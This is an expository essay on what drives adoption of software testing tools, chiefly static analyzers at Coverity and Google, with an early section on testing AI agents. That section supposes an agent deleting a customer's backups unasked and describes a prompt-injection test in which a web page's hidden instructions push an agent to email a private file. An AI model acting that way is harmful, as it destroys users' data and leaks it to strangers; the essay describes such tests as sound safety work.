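# What determines whether AI safety testing tools are adopted by practitioners

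## What the testing tools do and how adoption is measured

AI safety testing tools are programs that help developers find out how an AI system behaves, and especially how it misbehaves, before its users do. Software that looks for faults in other software is much older. Bell Labs described Lint, an automatic checker for C programs, in 1978, and similar tools have appeared steadily since, but programmers have often left them unused. Researchers have been asking why for well over a decade. These older tools are the natural place to begin because they have been studied for much longer than tools for AI.

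### What goes in and what comes out

A static analyzer is a program that looks for faults in source code without running it. It outputs warnings, each with a file name, a line number and a message. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) includes a warning that Facebook's analyzer, Infer, produced for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The OpenSSL code stores the address returned by a function call and reads data at that address two lines later. The function can return no address (a "null" pointer), and the read would then crash the program. To see this, a programmer would have to follow the call five procedures deep. OpenSSL's developers fixed the fault, along with 14 others that the Facebook team reported.

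Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash or misbehave. To fuzz a program that opens image files, a developer first writes a fuzz harness, a small piece of code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs into the program. The fuzzer then takes a valid image, alters some bytes, feeds it in, and repeats this many thousands of times. One altered file might declare 60,000 rows of pixels but contain only ten, so the program reads past the end of its memory and crashes. The fuzzer outputs that file, which anyone can use to reproduce the crash. Continuous fuzzing repeats the process automatically as the code changes.

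An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in several steps through tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or an API. Its scaffold is the software around the model that manages its tool calls, memory and permissions. A behavioural test puts an agent in a scenario and compares what it does with what it should or should not do. For instance, the tester gives an agent a shell and an instruction to free up disk space, on a machine where the largest folder holds a customer's only backups. The tester supplies the scenario and a criterion (no deleting backups without asking), and the test produces a record of the agent's actions and a verdict.

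Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at such a task a trial and its complete record a transcript. It runs several trials per task because a model's outputs vary between runs. The result is therefore a rate, such as "deleted the backups in 2 of 10 trials". A developer who edits the agent's instructions and then sees 3 of 10 has learned very little about whether the edit had an effect. A static analyzer normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code.

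In an adversarial test, the tester tries to make the agent misbehave, either directly or through text the agent reads. For example, the tester might ask the agent to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to email a private file to a stranger. The test again produces a transcript and a verdict, in this case whether the agent sent the file. Red teaming is the organised practice of such attacks.

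Ordinary code can check whether a file still exists or an email went out, but it can't easily check whether the agent misled the customer about what it had deleted. For questions like that, many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and scores or labels the behaviour in it. The judge also makes mistakes, so a bad score may reflect a fault in the agent or in the judge.

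### Right alarms, wrong alarms and ignored alarms

A true positive is a report of a fault that can occur, and a false positive is a report of one that cannot. A false negative is a fault that the tool is designed to find but misses. The same terms apply to agents, with "misbehaviour" in place of "fault". Anthropic describes an agent that "failed" a test as written even though it had found a better solution for the user, which is effectively a false positive.

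Writers on these tools generally use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of reports that are wrong. In statistics, the phrase means the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which can be a very different number. A test that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless changes and 10 real faults has a statistical false-positive rate of 5%, but 50 of the 60 reports a developer sees (83%) are wrong.

Developers lose time checking false warnings. *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) collects earlier estimates of roughly 40 warnings per thousand lines of code, and three to eight minutes to decide whether each one is real. At those rates, a project of 100,000 lines starts with about 4,000 warnings, which take 200 to 530 hours to check.

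Google's engineers use a different measure, the effective false positive. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines it as a reported issue on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the issue is real. A correct report therefore counts against the tool if the developer does not understand it and takes no action, while a mistaken report does not count if the developer tidies up the code anyway.

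The second case happened at Google about once a week for a while. In 2014 the team behind Error Prone, a set of checks in the company's Java compiler, added one for calls that pass too many values to a certain text-formatting function. The function fills only `%s` placeholders, so if a programmer writes `%d files in %s` and passes two values, one is left over. Programmers kept filing complaints that the check was wrong, and in every case it was right. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`, although the analysis was no more accurate than before.

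The fix rate is the share of reported issues that developers resolve. Suppose a tool produces 100 reports, of which 80 are real. Developers fix 30 of the real issues and change the code in response to 5 of the 20 mistaken reports. The false positive rate is then 20% and the fix rate is 35%. The remaining 65% of reports, which developers don't act on, are effective false positives.

Distefano and colleagues prefer to track which reports engineers act on, because judging every report by hand in a large and fast-changing codebase would take far too long. False negatives are even harder to measure because undiscovered bugs can't be counted, so they count only the missed bugs that later come to light. They also point out that a tool that reports only when the evidence is strong will usually miss more bugs. The weakness of a fix rate is that it depends on the engineers as well as the tool. It will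 fall when engineers are busy with deadlines, and a tool can achieve a high rate by reporting trivial problems.

### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A practitioner could obtain the tool and run it | A public release with documentation |
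| Tried | Someone has run it at least once on real work | A published result, a configuration file, a survey answer |
| Routine use | It runs by default on ordinary changes, and developers normally act on its findings | Logs of runs on successive changes, together with a fix rate |
| Gate | Its failure blocks a change, a build or a release | A setting that makes the check compulsory, and examples of blocked changes |

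A long time can pass between the first row and the third. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) describes a flaw in the X Window System, the graphics software on many Unix machines, that could in some cases give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The flaw entered the code in 1991. The free static analyzer cppcheck found it in 2014, five years after the tool's release, and other tools could have found it earlier.

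A gate can be very simple. Google has one that refuses any change whose description contains the words "DO NOT SUBMIT".

Download counts show that a tool is available and that a person or machine downloaded it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate" because local caches lower them, scripts inflate them, and unofficial mirrors can do either. One of its sample queries returns 26 million downloads of a single testing package in thirty days. That figure doesn't measure how many people used the package or what they did with the results.

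Stars on GitHub, the main host for open-source code, are an even weaker measure of adoption, because people can star a project to bookmark or compliment it without ever installing it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which stars correlate only moderately with actual use. Its own search, covering July 2019 to December 2024, found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Most promoted short-lived malware, but projects built on AI and language models were among the main beneficiaries of the rest. Six million is under 2% of the 326 million stars in the paper's data, so fakes alone do not make the average count meaningless. They are a smaller problem than sincere stars from people who never installed the tool.

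A company's statement that "we evaluate our models" is evidence of the second level at most. It indicates that someone ran a test at some point, but not which version they tested, whether they tested the next one, or whether a bad result has ever changed anything.

Beller and colleagues found that measured adoption depends on how adoption is defined. They found signs of a static analyzer in the documentation, configuration files or build settings of 59% of 122 popular open-source projects. They also wrote to the projects, and 36 replied. Of these, 77% used an analyzer, but most described their use as sporadic, running the tool when a change seemed to warrant it. Only 36% refused contributions that introduced new warnings. With a 30% response rate, the sample probably leans towards projects that care about such tools, so the true figures may be lower.

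The traces were also unreliable. Three of the projects that replied showed signs of an analyzer but used none. Bash, for example, still mentioned a tool it had given up. Seven projects used more analyzers than the traces suggested. In a separate analysis of 168,214 projects, Beller and colleagues found that most configuration files never change after they are added. An unchanged file could mean that the team is satisfied with its setup or that it tried the tool and forgot about it, so here a configuration file is evidence only that a team tried the tool.

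### Six reasons to ignore a tool

Google's engineers open *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* with six reasons, drawn from earlier work, why developers do not use static analyzers or ignore their warnings:

- Not integrated. The tool sits outside the developer's normal work or takes too long to run.
- Not actionable. The warning gives the developer nothing to do next.
- Not trustworthy. Developers do not believe the results, for instance because of past false positives.
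- Not manifest in practice. The fault is possible in theory but does not actually show up.
- Too expensive to fix. The repair costs or risks too much.
- Not understood. The developer cannot tell what the warning means.

Batch reporting means running a tool over the whole codebase and giving developers a list of findings separately from their current work. Review-time reporting means showing a finding as a comment on a code change while colleagues are reviewing it.

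All six explanations could apply to an agent test: a run that takes all night, a score of 6.2 with no indication of what to change, a judge that labels politeness as deception, a scenario no customer would ever set up, a flaw that only a new model could fix, or a transcript so long that nobody can tell what went wrong. These examples are hypothetical, and the six remain candidate explanations until a case supports them. The earlier work behind the list includes accounts from Coverity, which sells a static analyzer, and from Facebook, so those two cases can illustrate the list but not independently confirm it. The AI cases come closer to a real test.

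### What twenty developers said

The list also draws on *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), an interview study by Johnson, Song and colleagues. They interviewed 16 professional developers at one large company and 4 graduate students with industry experience, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The researchers first asked participants about their past experience with analyzers, then watched them use one while thinking aloud, and finally asked them to sketch or describe the tool they would like to have. In many cases, participants used FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java, on an open-source project. One researcher sorted the statements in the transcripts by topic, and the others checked the sorting.

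All 20 thought static analysis was worth using. The table shows how many still had complaints and how many had something good to report.

| Topic | Praise | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the developer's workflow | 7 | 15 |
| Presentation of the output | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

Nearly all participants wanted to know what the problem was, why it was a problem and what to do instead, and felt that the tools did not tell them. Most also wanted suggested fixes, although one had spent time repairing the damage from automatic changes and another worried that a fix would alter what the code did. Some thought that false positives and the large number of warnings would be easier to tolerate if the tool presented them better. Several called it "painful" to switch to a separate view in FindBugs to see the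 full list of bugs. Some wanted the tool to run in the background of their editor, while one, who did not use that kind of editor, wanted the checks in the compiler.

The interviews provide direct evidence on four of the six reasons (integration, action, trust and understanding) but hardly any on the cost of repair. They also have clear limits, most of which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in the sample had used an analyzer, so the interviews leave out people who had never heard of one. Each session began with an outline of the research goals, which may have influenced the answers. The number of complaints doesn't measure how strongly they affect use, since 19 people can dislike a tool's messages and still use it every day. The study also didn't test whether fixing a problem people complained about would increase use.

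Later work reports the same complaints but doesn't quite close that gap. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on analyzers that look for security flaws. Over two-thirds mentioned false positives, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common problem. Slow setup, manual effort and disrupted workflow followed. Because papers in a field repeat one another's complaints, the 89 papers amount to far fewer than 89 independent observations.

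Researchers can also inspect the tools directly. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) summarises a study in which Nachtigall and colleagues set up and ran 46 static analysis tools. More than half gave too little detail in their warnings, and more than three-quarters offered poor suggestions for a fix. These findings support at least the complaint that the warnings are hard to understand.

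### Design or pressure

All of this suggests one explanation of adoption, which is that developers use a tool when its design makes it worth their while, with few false alarms, clear messages and a place in their existing work. The rival explanation is that they use a tool when they have an outside reason to, such as a request from a manager or customer, a colleague who will not approve a change without it, or a law. On this view, a poorly designed tool that is required will be adopted more than a well-designed one that is optional.

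The survey by Witschey and colleagues supports both. They asked developers how far they agreed with statements about security tools, then calculated how much the odds of using such tools rose with each one-point increase in agreement on a five-point scale. The strongest predictor was having seen what others do with the tools, which multiplied the odds by 4.46. "My superiors expect me to use security tools" was next at 4.37, followed by the belief that the tools are cost-effective at 3.95. Having understandable results multiplied the odds by only 1.96, although results that were hard to understand were the main complaint in the 2013 interviews.

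That seems to be evidence for pressure, but it isn't decisive, because the answers are self-reported and the relationships are correlations. People who use a tool will naturally have seen more of others using it, and may come to think it cost-effective because they already use it. The analysis also counted occasional users as adopters, so the ratios compare people who have at least tried a tool with people who never use one. Different factors may lead occasional users to become routine ones.

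Nor do the two explanations separate neatly inside a company. Google's managers typically do not order engineers to use static analyzers. Yet some of the checks stop the code from compiling, and reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with the automated comments. An individual programmer might be forgiven for not calling this voluntary. (On the other side, Google lets a check block compilation only if it meets a strict standard on unwanted alarms, so the compulsion rests on design.)

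The best evidence on whether design or outside pressure drives adoption would come from cases where only one of them changes. If developers ignore an analyzer's reports but start fixing the problems once the reports appear somewhere else, with the same error rate and no new orders, that suggests design matters more. Pressure is the likelier explanation if they neglect a tool for years and then adopt it, unaltered, in the month a customer or a law requires it. Even then, we would need to check what level of adoption the pressure produced, because people can run a compulsory test on every release and never act on what it finds.

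## Coverity: selling a bug finder to outside companies

Coverity's analyzer began as a research project at Stanford University, where Dawson Engler and his students ran it mostly on Linux. They turned it into a product in 2002, and by December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what went wrong along the way. Nine of its ten authors were current or former Coverity employees, and the tenth, Engler, advised the company. The article is a vendor's recollection in anecdotes and rules of thumb, with no controlled comparison, and it warns readers about drawing lessons from a single case. But much of it concerns failures and lost sales, which a vendor has little reason to invent.

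Customers usually first saw the product in a trial. Coverity sent a salesperson and an engineer, who ran the tool on the customer's code in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon. The engineer had never seen the code, which could be millions of lines long, so there was no time to pick out the best reports. Most companies that bought the tool then ran it in their nightly build, the automatic process that turns all the source code into a working program. These batch runs had to finish within 12 hours, or 24 for the largest codebases.

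### Finding the code

An analyzer needs every source file and the exact settings the company uses to compile it. The build system holds this information, but customers would not let Coverity change it. At first, Coverity's engineers ran `make`, a common build program, recorded the commands it printed, replaced the compiler's name with their own tool's, and ran the commands again. Then one potential customer asked what `make` was. It used a different build system, so Coverity had to move on to other prospects.

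Another customer asked why they had to reinstall Linux after running the tool. The customer's version of `make` printed folder names in an unusual format, which Coverity's script misread as blank, so the script moved to the top of the file system instead of the project's folder. The build, which had full administrator rights, then ran a routine command to delete everything in the current folder and wiped the machine.

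The lasting solution was to start the customer's own build and intercept every request it made to the operating system. The customer types `cov-build` before the usual build command, and the tool records which compiler runs, in which folder and with which options, so nobody has to alter the build. *A couple billion lines of code later*, slides by Chou, Chelf and colleagues for an earlier talk by Engler, calls this "probably" the crucial technical feature behind the company's early success, perhaps more important than the quality of the analysis. That is the builders' own judgement, but it is plausible, since even an excellent analysis can't find bugs in code it never receives. Interception still failed at one large company, where the build engineer only ever pressed a button and had no command to type.

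### Reading the code

The tool then had to parse the code, meaning work out its grammatical structure. A published standard defines the C language, but programmers write whatever their compiler accepts, and compilers accept a good deal that the standard forbids. At a large networking company, one important shared file contained this line:

`void foo(int a, int a);`

One company had a shared file that gave two inputs of a function the same name, which is illegal in C. The company's compiler accepted the file, but Coverity's tool rejected it, along with the other source files that included it. Customers who saw this kind of failure concluded that a tool that couldn't compile their code would never find bugs in it.

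Coverity's engineers wrote translation code for each compiler, from 160 lines for the easiest of 18 to 1,848 for the hardest. They also added more than 400 special cases to the parser they had licensed from another company. This work occupied a full-time team. Customers almost never shared their source code, so sales engineers had to type out the problem lines from memory. The company resorted to eBay to find some very old compilers.

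Customers had little reason to help, because the person running the tool was often a build engineer whose only measure of success was that every program in the nightly build finished without an error. Changing working code to satisfy an analyzer wasn't part of that job. Coverity therefore took on the upkeep itself. A free tool without a paid team would have left that work to its users.

### Correct reports that programmers rejected

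Once the tool ran, programmers had to believe it. In one trial it reported that the body of a loop like this could never run:

```c
for (i = 1; i < 0; i++)
    ...
```

The first part sets `i` to 1. The second part is a condition that the program tests before every pass, including the first. Since 1 is not less than 0, the program skips the loop and never reaches `i++`, which would add 1 to `i`. The programmer called the report a false positive because "a loop executes at least once". (This is true of another kind of loop in C, which may explain the mistake.) The report was already right, so a more accurate analysis would not have helped.

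Another programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, and after a heated argument offered to agree to disagree. Others accepted that a bug was real but did not mind. When Coverity's staff asked what would happen if the program hit the bug, these programmers shrugged and said that it would crash and they would get a call.

Chou and colleagues describe a very different reaction to the same type of report at a company that made chemotherapy machines. The tool flagged as unreachable some code that set the order in which the machine used two drug tubes, depending on which tube it was given. The test for the second tube was an accidental copy of the test for the first, so the instructions for the second could never run. Someone ran out of the meeting to fix it. Both reports were correct, but this audience understood the fault and could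 see how it might harm a patient.

Bessey and colleagues found that programmers who did not understand a report usually called it false instead of looking further. Google would count such a report as an effective false positive. Coverity's sales staff therefore invited as many people as possible to the results meeting. A larger group was more likely to include someone who understood the bug or had suffered from a similar one, and who could argue on the staff's behalf.

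The engineers also dropped checks whose reports were too hard to explain to users. For many years these included checks for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of two parts of a program running at once, even though such errors were not especially difficult to find. As a result, the product lagged behind the research version in some ways. The engineers put their most sophisticated analysis into suppressing false alarms, because users don't need an explanation of a report they never see.

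### False alarms and the tool's champion

In the experience of Bessey and colleagues, false reports easily cause problems once they exceed 30% of the total. People start to ignore the tool and miss the real bugs among the false reports. They also begin to dismiss complicated but correct reports, which makes the tool look even less accurate. Coverity aimed to keep false reports under 20% in its established checks, and typically chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more bugs.

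The 30% figure is a rule of thumb that suits the seller, and the article gives no data for it. Customers' own counts of false positives would have included correct reports that they rejected. Black Duck, which now sells Coverity, still advertises the tool's low false-positive rate as crucial to adoption.

The first few reports mattered most, because people tended to write off the tool if about the first three were wrong. If each report independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the first three are all wrong in 2.7% of trials, or about one in 37. At 20%, this happens in one trial in 125. The true risk is probably higher, because a single misreading of a customer's code can produce many false reports at once.

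An expensive tool also needs a champion, someone with enough power inside the customer's company to argue for it, and champions often have at least one enemy. An obviously silly false alarm lets that enemy ridicule the champion, a danger that the average error rate doesn't capture. Chou (2011), one of Coverity's founders, warns in the slides *Static Analysis Tools in Industry* that a tool can lose its credibility over a single "dumb looking" false positive. This mattered to Coverity because it mostly sold licences for one or three years, and customers whose developers ignored the tool were unlikely to renew.

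People who had seen the tool work also recommended it to new employers. One networking company agreed to buy the tool and laid off 110 people a week later. Some of those people suggested a trial at their next employers, which led to four sales. By 2009 selling had become much easier, which Bessey and colleagues credit to potential customers knowing someone who used such a tool. That fits the survey by Witschey and colleagues, in which having seen others use security tools was the strongest predictor of using them.

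Even an accurate tool's list of reports can get worse over time because, as Chou points out, developers fix the real bugs and the false reports remain. If 20 of 100 reports are false and developers fix 60 of the real bugs, half of the remaining 40 reports are false. Coverity therefore stored users' verdicts on reports and reapplied them automatically on later runs, even if the surrounding code had changed.

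The best data on lost trust come from *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, in which Guo and Engler followed 2,125 Coverity reports on Linux from February 2006 to December 2007. For each of the two checks with the highest false-positive rates, developers examined 72% of the reports from the first scan, but only 37% and 41% of those from later scans. For all checks together, the share fell only from 63% to 59%.

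This supports Bessey and colleagues' account, although Engler is an author of both papers. But false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the share also fell from 65% to 48% for a check with the second-lowest false-positive rate of the twelve. Difficulty probably played a part too, since one developer admitted skipping reports that "looked too hard to diagnose".

### Churn between versions

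Customers wanted the same results from one run to the next, even if they had changed their code and upgraded the tool in between. Coverity's staff used the word "churn" for shifts in the set of reported bugs. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them over time. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, and the count jumped to 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had "undone" the team's work, and also wanted to know how Coverity had missed so many errors the first time. (Engler's earlier slides tell what seems to be the same story with 2,600 errors and version 3.5, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.)

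The new version found more bugs, so the line on the manager's graph went up. Bessey and colleagues observe that no manager gets a bonus for a rising bug count. Some companies never upgraded, and at least one large customer upgraded and then went back. Others refused to upgrade before a release, most often companies that used the tool as a gate. New reports would have been most valuable at that point, but they could also have delayed the release, so the pressure to pass the test discouraged these companies from using a better one.

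Customers also complained when known bugs disappeared from the list. To save time, the analyzer skipped a path through the code if it had already reached the same point in the same state. According to Engler's slides, version 2.0 explored the "true" side of each branch first and version 3.0 the "false" side, which changed the paths it skipped. The number of errors shifted by 20%, and customers were outraged.

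Coverity tried to keep churn in its results below 5% per release, which restricted its engineers considerably. They could not see most customers' code, so they often could not tell how an improvement would change the results, and this led them to give up whole classes of analysis. They also ruled out random search, an elegant way to handle programs with too many paths to explore in full. Keeping churn low is harder for tests of AI agents, because their results vary even when nobody has changed the agent or the test.

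Many customers with more than about 1,000 reports recorded the existing bugs as a "baseline" and fixed only new ones. This makes some sense, because old code has usually worked in practice and any repair might break it.

Churn continued after Coverity's early years. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) reports that a faulty Coverity update in August 2016 produced 3,085 alerts of a single type for the Firefox browser, and that all of them were gone 13 days later. Churn also affects other vendors' tools. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), three releases of Facebook's Infer gave very different totals on the same code, although all three found the same two faults in one of its files.

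### Users who put up with false alarms

Developers may still use a noisy tool if it finds some real bugs. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, Robert O'Callahan (2017) quotes a user of an unnamed, very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code, apparently at random. The user still thought it worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed. O'Callahan had also noticed developers on various projects working through "reams of false positives" in case some of the reports were real. When he worked on static analysis as a graduate student, the conventional wisdom was that developers would not use such a noisy tool, and he was not sure what had changed. His short blog post relies on one quotation and his own impressions.

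Engler's slides give the same 30% limit on false reports but add that some Coverity customers, security staff in particular, accept 70% or more. Facebook's engineers likewise tolerate more false alarms for security bugs. At five minutes per report, a reader spends about 6 minutes per real bug when 20% of reports are false, 7 minutes at 30% and 17 minutes at 70%, which is still well worth it for a specialist looking for a hole that attackers could use.

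Time alone can't explain why customers would give up at the 30% limit, since by the same arithmetic, going from 20% to 30% adds less than a minute per real bug. The limit makes more sense if ordinary developers, who have other work to do, stop reading once they lose trust in the tool, while specialists carry on because finding such bugs is their job. Research summarised in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) is consistent with this. Developers at Microsoft said they would accept some missed bugs if it meant far fewer false alarms, while projects with dedicated security staff engaged much more with what their tools found.

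Imtiaz and colleagues studied five open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, that had used Coverity for at least five years. Developers fixed only 27% to 50% of the alerts, yet the projects kept using the tool. But the service is free for open-source projects, and the researchers deliberately chose long-term users, so the study excludes projects that gave up on Coverity. The unfixed alerts were not necessarily false positives. In four of the five projects, developers had marked fewer than 8% of all alerts as false positives, and they had recorded no verdict on many of the others.

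## Google: three failed attempts with FindBugs and the system that followed

Google tried several analyzers, including Coverity's, and largely stopped using them. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to false positives, a poor fit with engineers' work and trouble handling the size of the codebase. The best-documented case is FindBugs, the free Java analyzer that many of Johnson and colleagues' interviewees used. Google's engineers tried three ways to get colleagues to act on its warnings, and all three failed. They then built a system that most of the company's software engineers were using daily by 2018.

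FindBugs looks for simple patterns that usually indicate a mistake, such as this one from Sun's Java Development Kit:

```java
public String foundType() {
    return this.foundType();
}
```

The programmer almost certainly meant to return a stored value called `foundType`. The parentheses after the name make the function call itself instead, and it keeps doing so until the program runs out of memory for calls and crashes. Google found and fixed more than 70 of these loops in its own code, according to *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2008).

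The FindBugs team judged 379 warnings in Sun's code and blamed only 5 on faulty analysis, a false-positive rate of about 1%. But another 160, or 42%, gave developers little reason to act because they concerned code that could never run or mistakes that probably had little or no effect.

### Three ways to deliver the same warnings

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night and showing each project's warnings on a web dashboard. Few engineers visited it because it lay outside their usual work. Ayewah and colleagues also report that the first database could not track a warning from one version of a file to the next, so developers couldn't tell whether it still applied, and warnings stayed on the list after someone had fixed the code. These stale warnings put developers off more than false positives did.

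In the second attempt, two engineers spent half their time reading FindBugs warnings and filing bug reports for developers. They filed more than 1,000 reports in six months and learned to prioritize the kinds of warning developers tended to fix. But filing a report often took more effort than fixing the code, and two engineers working half-time could not keep up as the company grew.

In May 2009 Google held a "Fixit" week in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 FindBugs warnings (42%). They filed bug reports for 1,746 of the reviewed warnings (44%) but fixed only 640 (16%). *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

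The 16% may be too low, because the 640 fixes may include only those recorded in bug reports. The FindBugs home page, *Find Bugs in Java Programs*, gives an early count of more than 1,700 bug reports, 600 of them marked as fixed. It also reports that engineers' changes had already made more than 1,100 of 3,800 issues (29%) disappear.

Even 29% is low, since more than 75% of the engineers' reviews called for a fix. (That is a share of reviews, not issues, and some alarming issues received more than ten reviews each.) The company-wide push got people to read the warnings and agree with them, but most of the bugs stayed in the code.

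The third attempt showed FindBugs' warnings as comments in code review, next to those of human reviewers. *Lessons* places this after the Fixit, but Ayewah and colleagues had already described it in 2008 and thought it was working. More than 200 users had confirmed or suppressed thousands of warnings in six months. But Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. *Lessons* gives two main reasons: developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of unwanted warnings, and personal filters meant that colleagues saw different results. Sadowski and colleagues add that results often arrived late or out of date. By 2014 only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

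### Turning a check into a compiler error

Meanwhile, Google's C++ engineers were having more success with checks inside the compiler. They had found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so they made each check produce an error that stopped the build. The Java team copied the approach in Error Prone.

Its first check concerned calls such as `checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")`, which stop the program with the quoted message if `uid` has no value. Some programmers had swapped the two arguments and written `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`. This tests the message instead, which always has a value, so the program continues even when `uid` is missing.

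Turning on such an error without preparation would break every project that already contained the mistake. The Error Prone team therefore cleans up first:

1. They run the new check over the whole codebase, on many machines at once.
2. The check generates a fix for each existing mistake, in this case by swapping the two parts back.
3. Another tool splits the fixes into small changes, each affecting one project, then tests them and sends them to the engineers who own the code.
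4. The owners review and approve the changes.
5. Once no instances remain, the team turns on the error. Anyone who makes the mistake from then on cannot build the program until they correct it.

The tools team therefore does most of the repairs to old code, and other developers mostly encounter the check when they make a new mistake. Coverity's customers also spared developers from dealing with old bugs by recording them as a baseline, but those bugs stayed in the code.

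A compiler check must report problems that are easy to understand and fix, and that concern correctness, not style. It must also produce no effective false positives, because a single false alarm stops someone's work. This standard excludes many checks for serious bugs, and a test of an AI agent could hardly meet it when its verdict varies between runs.

The team surveyed developers who had received fixes for existing code. Of these, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative, with one complaint about "busywork". In the surveys, developers who had just run into a compiler error considered 74% of the issues real problems, compared with 21% among developers who had received a fix for the same kind of mistake in existing code.

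*Lessons* attributes the gap to a "survivor effect". Testing and review have already caught many of the harmful mistakes by the time code enters the codebase, so those that remain are mostly harmless. This could account for the whole gap, even if developers take a warning no more seriously when it comes early. Suppose programmers make 100 mistakes, of which 74 are harmful. If testing and review catch 67 of those 74 and none of the harmless ones, 33 mistakes remain, and the 7 harmful ones are 21% of them. Early reporting would still be worthwhile, because it would save the effort of finding those 67 mistakes in some other way.

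### Warnings during code review

Google introduced Tricorder in July 2013, and it now runs many of the checks that cannot meet the compiler's standard. When an engineer sends a change for review, Tricorder runs a set of analyzers on it and posts their findings as comments in Critique, the company's review tool. By default it shows most findings only on lines the author has changed. The analyses typically have to finish within five to ten minutes. Reviewing a change of more than one line takes over an hour on average, so the author is usually waiting anyway.

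The criteria for a review comment resemble those for a compiler error but are looser.

| Criterion | Compiler error | Review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Easily understood | Easy for any engineer to understand |
| Actionable | Easy to fix, if possible with an automatic fix | Comes with guidance, but the fix may take more thought |
| Effective false positives | None | Less than 10% |
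| Importance | Affects correctness | Could significantly affect code quality |

Sadowski and colleagues give a slightly different list, which also requires a warning to appear at a "small but noticeable frequency". They reason that if a warning appears very often, the code it flags probably isn't causing real problems. Before launching a check, they run it on existing code and judge a sample of its findings by hand.

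Each comment has a "Not useful" button, which lets a developer send a bug report to the team that owns the analyzer. Through these reports, the Error Prone team learned that programmers were misreading its correct warning about `%s` placeholders, and reworded the message. Such misreadings were common. For one analyzer, 75% of the bug reports sent through Tricorder came from people who had misunderstood the message, and its owners fixed these problems by clarifying the text or linking to further documentation. Coverity's staff had to argue over such misunderstandings in meetings with customers, while Google's engineers could correct the wording once for everyone.

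Reviewers can also press a "Please fix" button to ask the author to deal with a finding. Many comments include a suggested fix that the author can apply with a click. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that authors often look at the suggestion and then make the change in their own editor, in which case the fix also helps to explain the warning.

If an analyzer gets too many "Not useful" clicks, its owners have to improve it. In 2015, an analyzer went on probation at a rate of 10%, and the Tricorder team could switch it off immediately if the rate rose above 25%. *Lessons* describes a stricter rule: the team disables any analyzer whose rate is above 10% until its owners improve it.

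The process could still be slow. In week 24 of 2014, a bug caused a sharp rise in complaints about an analyzer that checks documentation. The developer traced the cause from the bug reports and click records, but the fix did not come out until week 33.

### What the 10% measures

Sadowski and colleagues define an analyzer's not-useful rate as

"Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks).

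Each day in January 2018, Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks and 5,000 "Please fix" clicks, and authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes. The rate was 250 ÷ 8,250, or 3%. *Lessons* leaves out the fixes and divides "Not useful" clicks by "Please fix" clicks, which gives 250 ÷ 5,000, or 5%. Both figures are well below the ceiling.

Google puts Tricorder's overall effective false-positive rate at "just below 5%", which looks like the same click data (250 out of 5,250 is 4.8%). If so, the figure doesn't match Google's own definition of that rate, because the click rate leaves out findings that everyone ignores. Suppose Tricorder shows 100 findings. Reviewers ask for 19 fixes and the authors make them, one person clicks "Not useful", and everyone ignores the other 80. The click rate is 5%, but the effective false-positive rate is 81%.

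In 2014 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, which drew 716 "Please fix" and 48 "Not useful" clicks, together less than 1% of findings. Most of the rest were hidden because they were on unchanged lines, and Sadowski and colleagues could not measure how many findings developers saw. Many developers also fix an issue before a reviewer can click, which makes the click rate look worse than it should. The true rate could be well above or below 5%. Sadowski and colleagues also describe clicks as a good signal of "developer annoyance", which is an easier claim to defend.

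The 10% ceiling has no firm basis either. According to a footnote in *Lessons*, the paper's first author chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", although it later seemed to suit developers and match the limits at other companies. Sadowski and colleagues name Coverity as one of these companies, but Bessey and colleagues had earlier given its target as under 20%. Neither Google paper compares how developers behave under different ceilings, so 10% is a working rule that one successful system used.

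### Shared settings and simple checks

Personal settings let one developer undo another's work. If one person removes every unused import (a line that loads code the program never uses) but a colleague has hidden that warning, the colleague will soon add more. Sadowski and colleagues saw developers abandon tools for this reason.

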